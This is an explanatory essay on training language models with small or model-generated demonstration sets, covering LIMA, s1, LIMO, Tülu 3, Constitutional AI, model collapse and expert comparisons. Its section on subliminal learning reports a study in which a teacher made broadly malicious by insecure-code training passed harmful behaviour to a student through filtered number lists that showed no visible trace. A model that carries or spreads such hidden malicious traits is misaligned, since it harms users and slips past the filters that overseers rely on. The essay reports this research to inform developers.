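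Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the models' predictions. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

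When Llama-2-7B was compared with its chat version on 1,000 questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were among the base model's top three predictions. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT alone, also had few shifted tokens. Most shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and shifted tokens were more common near the start of an answer. In one example about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's size and weight were unshifted.

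Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior without training. Their method, URIAL, places a general instruction and as few as three example answers in front of each question. The answers affirm the question, list points in detail and close with a summary that includes any safety warnings. On a test of 1,000 instructions, some strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their tuned versions, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. Three examples in the right style can evidently achieve much of what fine-tuning on a full dataset does, at least by the measures in that test.

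A small share of tokens can still make a large difference. In a 300-token answer, 77.7% agreement leaves about 67 positions where the base model ranks a different token first. One of them could be the "No" that opens a correct answer about ibuprofen. After that word, the base model may well rank every token of the explanation first, because the tuned model's "No" has already set the conclusion. The method therefore counts the explanation as agreement, even though the base model might not have started that line of reasoning.

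The comparison also covers only models trained as general assistants. It shows that tuning changed few of their word choices, but not how much a model could learn from demonstrations with many unfamiliar facts or methods. To measure that, researchers have to vary the demonstrations and check whether the model's answers are right.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) did this with models of several sizes from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. It found that task performance rises with the number of fine-tuning examples according to a power law, as gains from pretraining do. Each further gain takes more examples than the last, but there is no sharp point at which the data becomes sufficient. In mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts, a handful of examples taught the model the right style, but its accuracy was well below what more examples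 could achieve. With suitable training, the models also became better at using new knowledge. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

This is compatible with the flat scores in LIMA's quantity test, in which GPT-3.5 graded how helpful and well presented answers were. The later study scored tasks with objectively correct answers. Style can stop improving after a few hundred examples while accuracy continues to improve.

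The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to already have a capability. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters of the hypothesis have variously cited the few examples needed, the few parameters that must change, and the success of prompting alone. Critics have treated the need for many examples as evidence that the capability was missing. The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance using the model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, the post-trained models reached the same strong performance as the pretrained ones with far shorter programs. On this account, pretraining makes the performance possible, and later training makes it much easier to reach. A thousand demonstrations may be enough for some tasks and far too few for others, depending on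 how much information the model still needs.

### s1 and LIMO

In early 2025, two groups applied LIMA's approach to difficult mathematics. Their demonstrations contain reasoning traces, long passages in which the writer works through a problem, trying ideas and checking them before giving an answer. Both groups used their few examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant on other demonstrations, whereas LIMA's examples were the first demonstrations its model was trained on.

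Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 training questions from a pool of 59,029 drawn from 16 sources. The model trained on reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Some of the hardest questions in the pool, 182 probability problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams, came with handwritten expert solutions, but the researchers still used Gemini to generate new reasoning for them.

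Software also did most of the selecting. The researchers removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then discarded any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the models' attempts against reference solutions and sorted the questions by subject. The researchers then sampled evenly across subjects, favoring questions with long traces, and added 384 examples from sources they trusted. The final 1,000 examples cover 50 subjects.

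Training on this set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. (The paper's headline AIME score of 56.7% also relies on a trick called budget forcing, which makes the model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it tries to stop.)

The researchers' automated grader marked only 53.6% of the training answers correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. A model that improves this much from a dataset in which nearly half the answers are wrong is probably not learning many facts from it. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning activated this ability, which they liken to the superficial alignment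 hypothesis. They did not report results for a model trained only on correct traces, so more accurate data might still have helped.

The s1 experiments show the effect of selection clearly because the same model wrote the traces for every version. The table compares four versions. Its scores differ slightly from those above because of a limit on reasoning length.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) |
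|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen by the full method | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Careful selection beat random selection by four of 30 AIME problems and by smaller margins on other benchmarks. Training on the full set of 59,000 examples took 394 hours of processor time instead of seven, and did not clearly outperform training on the selected 1,000. But with only 30 AIME problems, the experiment cannot rule out that the other 58,000 examples help. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's advantage runs from −13 to +20 percentage points.

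The researchers later released an improved version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's traces with ones by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The grader judged 63.0% of the new answers correct. The dataset stayed small, but models wrote the traces in both versions, so the update doesn't compare models with people.

There are two datasets named LIMO. The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists an original set of 817 examples and a revised set of 800 released in July 2025. For the original set, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, gathered candidate solutions from human experts and AI specialists as well as from models. For the revised set, they sampled all the solutions from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

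The revised method chose solutions by a formula that weighted four features: length (30%), checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), and connecting words such as "therefore" (25%). Human judgment shaped the formula, because Ye and colleagues first read many solutions to decide which qualities they wanted. But the formula measures only visible signs of careful reasoning, so it would give a high score to a wrong argument that was long, hesitant, and self-checking.

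Fine-tuning on the original LIMO dataset raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%, and the revised version raised it to 63.3%. The revision replaced a partly human-written pool with a model-written one without lowering the score, although the questions and the selection method also changed. Scores on this test call for caution, because Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model before fine-tuning, using different settings. That differs from LIMO's 16.5% baseline by about three problems.

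Ye and colleagues came close to testing authorship directly. For 500 problems that had human solutions, they collected answers from people and models and sorted them into five levels of quality. Models trained on the best level beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500. Because the researchers sorted the answers by quality of reasoning, regardless of author, the result shows that the quality of the answers matters but not whether people or models wrote the better ones. The top level also required thorough self-checking, which a good mathematician often leaves out of a finished solution.

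The choice of starting model made a larger difference. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the gap to the better mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. LIMO's examples could bring out reasoning ability only if the model had already acquired it in earlier training.

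### More data before reinforcement learning

LIMA, s1 and LIMO all stop after supervised fine-tuning, but most current models go on to reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small dataset still suffices when reinforcement learning follows. Their "expert trajectories" are worked solutions written by DeepSeek's models, not by people. They fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples of s1.1 and on sets of about 102,000 and 889,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning to each model.

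Their analysis describes how performance grows during the second stage:

$$P_{\text{post}}=P_{\text{sft}}+\frac{A_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{sft}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after fine-tuning, $x$ is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and $A_{\text{post}}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches as $x$ grows. The researchers call the possible gain, $A_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{sft}}$, the model's plasticity. The model has made half of this gain when $x$ equals $C$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. A dataset can therefore help by raising the starting score or by leaving more room for improvement.

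According to the 2025 version of the paper, the small set brought Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to about 73.8, using roughly one seventy-fifth of the computing power that the largest set needed to reach the same level. The largest set eventually reached 76.3, a modest gain for 889 times as many examples. The difference was bigger in the second stage, where models trained on the largest set had an average plasticity of 9.4 points, 5.7 more than those trained on the small one. These ceilings are projections from fitted curves, not scores the models achieved.

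The results for the smaller Llama3.2-3B are measured scores, and the differences are much larger. Untrained, this model averaged 2.3.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (s1.1) | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000 (mixed difficulty) | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| 102,000 (harder problems) | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, training on harder problems helped this model a little, but training on more problems helped far more. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations left the model at 2.2, presumably because it produced too few correct solutions to reinforce.

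Ding and colleagues conclude that their results refute "less is more" for mathematical training that combines the two stages. This conclusion does not extend to LIMA, which used a much larger model, tested it on everyday requests and measured preferences instead of accuracy. LIMA also tested quantity by adding Stack Exchange answers to a set that already covered the needed style, whereas each new mathematics problem may require a method the student model has not yet learned.

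In these studies, the gain from about a thousand examples depended on what the model could do before training. LLaMA 65B could already write advice and stories, and Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics, so both improved greatly. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen1.5 could do less beforehand, and the same kind of small dataset left them far behind. Expert writing has the best chance of competing with model-generated data when the model is already capable, because a few hundred careful answers can cover the missing behavior. For weaker models, the volume of text needed is enough to make expert writing impractical. At half an hour per solution, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to write 889,000 solutions.

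## How models write training demonstrations, and how this fails

A teacher model can answer hundreds of thousands of prompts without a person taking half an hour to write each answer. A program sends it the prompts, collects the answers, discards those that fail a check, and trains a student model on the rest. People still choose the prompts, the teacher and the checks. Some of these choices affect the student more than the teacher's ability does, and a poor choice can produce a student that sounds competent but isn't.

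### One prompt through the pipeline

In this invented example, a developer wants a student model to get better at word problems and has a model write 100,000 of them from the viewpoints of different imaginary people. For a baker, the model writes: "I sold a third of my loaves to one café and 12 to another. A third café took half of what was left, and I took 14 home. How many did I bake?" The answer is 60.

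The developer removes near-duplicate problems and any that overlap with the test benchmarks, because training on test questions would inflate the student's scores. A small model then tries each remaining problem eight times. It solves the baker's problem three times, so the developer judges the problem neither too easy nor too hard and keeps it.

To choose a teacher, the developer has three candidates answer the same sample of problems, trains a copy of the student on each set of answers, and picks the teacher whose student does best. That teacher answers the baker's problem 16 times. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Thirteen answers give 60, two leave out the 12 loaves and give 42, and one reaches the length limit before finishing.

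Nobody has written a solution to this problem, so the program treats the most common answer as correct and discards the three solutions with other answers. One of the remaining 13 contains two mistakes that cancel out, but it passes because the program checks only the final number. A reward model scores the 13 for clarity, and the developer keeps the best five. Two of those are almost identical, so the developer removes one and trains the student on the remaining four with the ordinary SFT loss.

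The available checks depend on the task. For code, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes running each program, having a model write test cases, and keeping only the solutions that pass every stage. A wedding toast can't be tested this way, so the pipeline has to rely on a reward model or a model judge, whose scores then shape what the student learns.

### From 52,000 examples to more than a million

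In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks with one example each. A program showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. It then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks. For classification tasks it wrote the label first, because when it wrote the input first, most of its inputs fitted the same label. The program rejected any new task whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one.

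Self-Instruct produced 52,445 tasks and 82,439 demonstrations. One of the researchers checked 200 of the demonstrations and found an acceptable answer in only 58%. Yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which had learned from contractors' demonstrations. On 252 new everyday tasks, the fine-tuned model gave an acceptable answer about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001.

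GPT-3 wrote the demonstrations it was then trained on, so they could not contain knowledge it lacked. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly failed by rambling, like other base models. The faulty demonstrations usually still had the right format, which Wang and colleagues suggest made them useful.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on the same tasks and inputs with answers rewritten by the stronger text-davinci-003. The new model did 10% better in human ratings. Since only the answers had changed, this is direct evidence that a better writer helps, although both writers were models. Adding more of the original data brought little improvement beyond 16,000 instructions.

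Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the method in *Alpaca* and used text-davinci-003 as the teacher from the start. They trained LLaMA 7B on 52,000 of its answers. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind, and preferred the student's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

Later datasets contained more and longer answers. The largest in the table, OpenThoughts 3, consists of long reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science. The token totals are Lambert's estimates from *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, and the averages are those totals divided by the number of demonstrations.

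| Dataset | Year | Demonstrations | Training tokens | Tokens per demonstration | Main writer of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 | text-davinci-003 |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | 500 million | 530 | GPT-4o and other models |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 | QwQ-32B |

From Alpaca to OpenThoughts 3, the number of demonstrations rose 23-fold and the number of tokens a thousandfold.

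A model that writes thousands of prompts tends to repeat itself. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes trying to prevent this by prompting GPT-4o with about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. GPT-4o wrote mathematics problems and their solutions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The mathematics and Python sets make up 30% of the SFT data.

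Removing them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as a required number of paragraphs, from 72.8 to 53.6. The effect on mathematics was small and mixed. The prompts for precise instructions covered the same 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, so part of the gain from including them came from practicing for the test. Training data can also overlap with a test by accident. The Tülu team removed 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset because those problems matched the MATH benchmark.

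People wrote about a fifth of the demonstrations in Tülu 3, although it is known as a synthetic dataset. Most of these came from FLAN v2, which reuses answers from older research datasets, and Aya, a multilingual collection written by volunteers. The paid writers of No Robots and the volunteers of OpenAssistant supplied under 2% of all demonstrations. The team kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to replace answers written by weaker models.

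### Which stages matter

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the stages of their pipeline separately in more than 1,000 experiments. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 31,600 examples and measured its average score on eight benchmarks.

When the same teacher answered the questions, students trained on the best source of coding questions scored 17.2 points higher than those trained on the worst. It didn't seem to matter whether people or models had written the questions, and in mathematics the best human-written and model-written sources did equally well. Training on coding questions from the two best sources beat mixing 16 sources by about 5 points. Choosing harder questions, or those that drew longer answers from a model, added another 4 to 6 points in mathematics and code.

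Filtering the answers brought no clear gain. Students trained only on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 61.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for students trained on the same number of random answers. This suggests that the developer in the baker example could have skipped the majority vote. It also fits with s1, whose training set helped even though nearly half its answers were wrong. But both studies used long traces from strong reasoning models, where a wrong result may follow many useful steps, while a short answer with an invented drug dose has no useful steps to make up for the error.

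For the final dataset, Guha and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per question and did not filter them. The student they trained on this dataset scored 53% on AIME 2025, a later edition of the competition used to test s1. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 38%.

### What large developers report

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data NVIDIA used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 items, half of them for SFT. The other 10,000 or so were ratings of answers, which NVIDIA used to train the reward model that filtered and ranked the synthetic data.

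NVIDIA generated many of its prompts from lists of topics and keywords, but also included real users' questions. A model's answers to the synthetic prompts received higher helpfulness scores than its answers to the real ones, which suggests the synthetic prompts were easier.

For Llama 3, by contrast, Meta used prompts that people had written or collected, and the model wrote the answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the latest version of the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Each round of training produced a better model, which then wrote the next round's answers.

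DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes about 800,000 SFT examples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, sampled from an earlier version of the model and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and partly reused SFT data from an older model, DeepSeek-V3. People cleaned up some of the few thousand model-written traces that started the process. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that Ling's developers started with one to two million examples from human annotators and open datasets, then added synthetic data.

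These figures are hard to compare because "synthetic" has no fixed meaning. Lambert applies it to any training data that a model generated in part. That includes Llama 3's human prompts with model answers, but also model-written prompts with human answers, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They took human-written text from the web, had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer, and then had the model select the best pairs for training. A developer could truthfully call this dataset synthetic even though people wrote every answer in it.

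Some recent reports give much less detail about training data. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) notes that the DeepSeek-V4 paper is more than 50 pages long but describes the data in two paragraphs.

### The cost of an answer

The 82,439 demonstrations that GPT-3 wrote for *Self-Instruct* cost about $600, or 0.7 cents each. Alpaca's cost under $500, or less than a cent each. Developers rarely publish what they pay people to write answers. The nearest figure is Lambert's estimate that, for preference data, a human judgment costs from $1 to over $10 and a model's judgment less than a cent. Writing an answer usually takes longer than choosing between two, so a human-written demonstration probably costs more than a judgment. Even at a dollar each, human-written answers to Alpaca's prompts would have cost a hundred times its budget.

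The gap is narrower for reasoning traces, which are about 40 times as long as Alpaca's answers, and for pipelines that discard most of their samples. In the baker example, the pipeline keeps four of the teacher's 16 answers. Neither factor changes the comparison much, because a person would also need far longer to write a full reasoning trace than a short answer.

### People write the principles, models write the answers

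Expert time goes further if people write general rules and a model applies them. Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this in 2022, in the paper *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. People wrote a short list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A model that was already helpful then answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The model revised each answer several times, each time first criticizing it in light of a principle chosen at random.

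A user might ask how to drug a neighbor's barking dog, as in one of LIMA's tests. A model's first draft might give a dose. The model then critiques the draft using a principle against helping with harmful acts, and its revision might refuse and suggest talking to the neighbor or the local council. The student trains on the question and a revised answer, without the critiques. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices serve as preference data for reinforcement learning.

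Besides the list, people contributed over 40,000 of the roughly 183,000 provocative prompts, and the helpful model that wrote the drafts had been trained on human preference data. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reduced human work further. In its method, a base model generates the prompts, including adversarial ones on a range of topics, starting from a small seed set like the one *Self-Instruct* used.

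Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in 2024, teaches the student model the rules themselves. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with OpenAI's written safety policy, and writes a reasoning trace that works out which rules apply, followed by an answer. A judge model with access to the policy discards poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the student on the remaining traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them, before training it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that the method made its models harder to trick into harmful answers and reduced needless refusals.

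In both methods, one sentence from an expert can influence thousands of answers. But a principle can only help the writing model use knowledge it already has. The principle "Warn about drug interactions" would improve an answer about warfarin only if the model knows which drugs interact with warfarin.

### Students that copy the style but not the ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) challenged the idea that a small model could cheaply acquire a large one's abilities, as Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher had suggested. They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students closed little or none of the gap between their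 base models and ChatGPT. Adding imitation data barely helped, while starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

The student models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers of the right length, and crowd workers often missed the factual errors in them. Alpaca had shown signs of the same problem. Taori and colleagues noted that its answers were short like its teacher's, but that it invented facts more often than its teacher did. In one example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital is Dodoma.

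Imitation did work on tasks that the training data covered. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate questions and answers like those in one factual benchmark. Training on them improved accuracy on that benchmark, whereas training on broad chat data lowered it. The OpenThoughts student model also scored far higher on mathematics competitions after training on many worked solutions to difficult problems. Those tests check the final answer, so a confident tone can't raise the score. Short answers to general questions mostly show a student how an assistant sounds, but it can acquire skill from a teacher if the demonstrations show how to do the work, cover enough of the task, and build on what it learned in pretraining.

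Models can also copy style from human-written demonstrations. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on teachers' feedback on essays. The model copied the teachers' expressions and overused some of their habits. Questions appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the comments it was trained on. It also used fewer different words than the teachers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often.

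### Stronger teachers that teach worse

In three studies that trained students on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, the strongest teacher never produced the best student. This is evidence against the idea that students mainly acquire ability from the answers. The table gives scores as percentages, which are comparable only within a row because each study used different benchmarks.

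| Study | Strongest teacher | Score of its student | Best teacher | Score of its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues (mathematics data) | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | QwQ-32B | 44.2 |
| Raoof and colleagues (agent tasks) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9 | GLM-4.7 | 18.2 |
| *Learning to Learn from Context* | Kimi-K3 | 19.7 | A mid-ranked model | 22.8 |

Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 records of models carrying out computer tasks step by step. Of the five teacher models, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at such tasks, but the student trained on its records was clearly the worst. The order of the top three students is less certain. GLM-4.7's student ranked first on the study's standardized measure, but the student of Kimi K2.5, a newer model, had a slightly higher simple average.

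One possible reason is that the strongest teacher's demonstrations lacked its reasoning. Lambert notes that commercial providers stopped returning their models' full reasoning traces. A student model trained on such demonstrations has to learn to produce each command without seeing the reasoning that led to it. Raoof and colleagues did not test this explanation.

That explanation would not account for DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams, yet QwQ-32B was the better teacher. QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's text may have been more familiar to the student and easier to learn from. Guha and colleagues did not separate this effect from other differences between the two teachers.

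A student model may learn to reason at greater length from its teacher without scoring higher for it. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students reasoned at about the same length as their teachers. Kimi-K3's student produced a median of 4,109 tokens of reasoning and GLM-5.2's student produced 2,936, but the two scored about the same.

Training on a teacher's answers can make a capable student worse. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B lost up to 10.02% on a coding benchmark after training only on a teacher's text. Among the methods compared, those that used more of the teacher's text generally had larger losses. A method that combined teacher and student text improved the model, even when the teacher wrote as much as 78% of the tokens.

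A student's own wording isn't always preferable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared teacher-written and student-written demonstrations that had the same content and were meant to instill a trait, such as concern for animal welfare. The teacher-written text instilled the trait more strongly but preserved less of the model's accuracy on science questions. A developer who wants to change a model may have to accept some damage from training it on unfamiliar text.

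Developers should judge a teacher model by how well the students trained on its answers perform. Trial runs like those in the baker example take few resources compared with generating a million answers from the wrong model.

### Model collapse

Problems can also build up over several generations of models. If each one trains on the previous one's output, rare facts and phrasings disappear first, because a finite sample may not include them and the next model can't learn what its data lacks. A simple statistical example shows the effect. Suppose a program estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from $M$ samples, draws $M$ new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after $n$ rounds is

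$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. With 100 samples per round, only about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline in language models. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation became worse at predicting real text, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round.

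Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away old data. They tested both replacing the data with new text each round and adding the new text to everything collected so far. In a simplified mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the error grows as the sum $1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots$, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value. In their experiments with language models, performance also held steady when they kept the original data.

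Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" for post-training, and lists human data, varied teacher models, removal of duplicates and strong filters as ways to avoid it. Most SFT pipelines run for only a few rounds and start from a base model trained on a vast amount of human text. Llama 3's developers repeatedly trained it on its own answers, but new human prompts and a reward model added outside information each time.

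The reply is convincing about total collapse, but a single round of training can still cause a milder loss of variety. The essay-feedback model used a smaller vocabulary than the teachers it imitated, so a second model trained on its comments would learn from a narrower range of words. Filtering for quality doesn't necessarily help, because a judge with fixed preferences may discard unusual good answers along with bad ones.

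### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filters work by finding something wrong with an answer, so they can miss a trait that leaves no visible trace in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can pass on a trait this way. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and used a program to remove any output that was not a plain list of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

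The same happened with a harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Its student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, and the mathematics of gradient descent suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and a small change $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its trait. For any prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters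 change by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and so

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about, so imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits as well. If the student starts from different parameters, its matrix is different too, and its step can point away from the teacher's change. The argument covers only a single small step, so it explains the experiments but doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer in a long training run.

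The obvious way to keep a student model from picking up its teacher's unwanted traits is to choose a teacher from another model family. But developers often use their own earlier models, as Meta did for Llama 3, and a student may learn more easily from text written by a model in its own family. Developers who do this need to test the teacher for unwanted traits before it writes any demonstrations, as well as inspect the demonstrations themselves.

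## Whether experts or models write the better answer

Developers turned to model-written answers because they cost less, but a developer who could afford experts would still want to know which answers are better. Meta made a small comparison of the two in 2023 while building Llama 2, and the result changed how it spent its annotation budget.

### The 180 examples behind Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta started with public instruction datasets but found many of them lacking in variety and quality. Meta set aside millions of these examples and paid outside vendors, whose annotators wrote both prompts and answers, stopping after it had collected 27,540 demonstrations. The models improved notably, although demonstrations from different vendors produced markedly different results.

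To check the quality of this data, the researchers compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the model they had trained on it. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive". They decided that annotators' time would be better used on preference data, and Meta then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

This was a weak test of whether humans or the model wrote better answers. The paper reports no win rate for the 180 examples and doesn't describe the comparison as blind, and the people judging had built the model. Even a blind test of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points if the two sides tied. The human writers were vendors' annotators, and the paper doesn't describe them as specialists in their subjects.

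Still, rough equality was enough to justify the change, because a model can answer the same prompt many times. Suppose its answers vary in quality exactly as the annotators' do, and a perfect judge picks the best of $K$ samples. Each of the $K+1$ answers, including the human one, is equally likely to be the best, so

$$\Pr(\text{best model answer beats the human answer})=\frac{K}{K+1}$$

With four samples the chance is 80%, and with ten it is 91%. Meta used this approach in its later training rounds, keeping the sample that its reward model scored highest. The formula exaggerates the benefit, though. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched its annotators' preferences in only 63% of comparisons, and in 81% of those where the annotators had called one answer significantly better. Samples from one model also tend to share the same faults, and when they do, choosing among them helps little.

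### Doctors on HealthBench Professional

Doctors answering medical questions are a much harder standard to beat than vendors' annotators, but OpenAI's first HealthBench, from 2025, suggested that models could beat them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' own.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder version, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. The tasks cover consultations, medical writing and research. Doctors wrote a rubric for each task, and OpenAI also had doctors write answers, giving them unlimited time and access to the web. The table gives the scores, out of 100, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

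| Writer of the answers | Score | Difference from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Doctors | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for medical professionals, and it can search peer-reviewed literature. It used the same model as the system in the second row, so the extra 10.9 points came from the tools and instructions around the model.

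A score of 43.7 does not mean that doctors were right 43.7% of the time. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how the scoring combines a rubric with a penalty for length. For an answer of $L$ characters, where $L$ is more than 2,000, the score is

$$s=\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{positive points available}}-0.0000294\,(L-2000)$$

Shorter answers lose no points, while a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 out of 100. The benchmark averages these scores over all 525 tasks.

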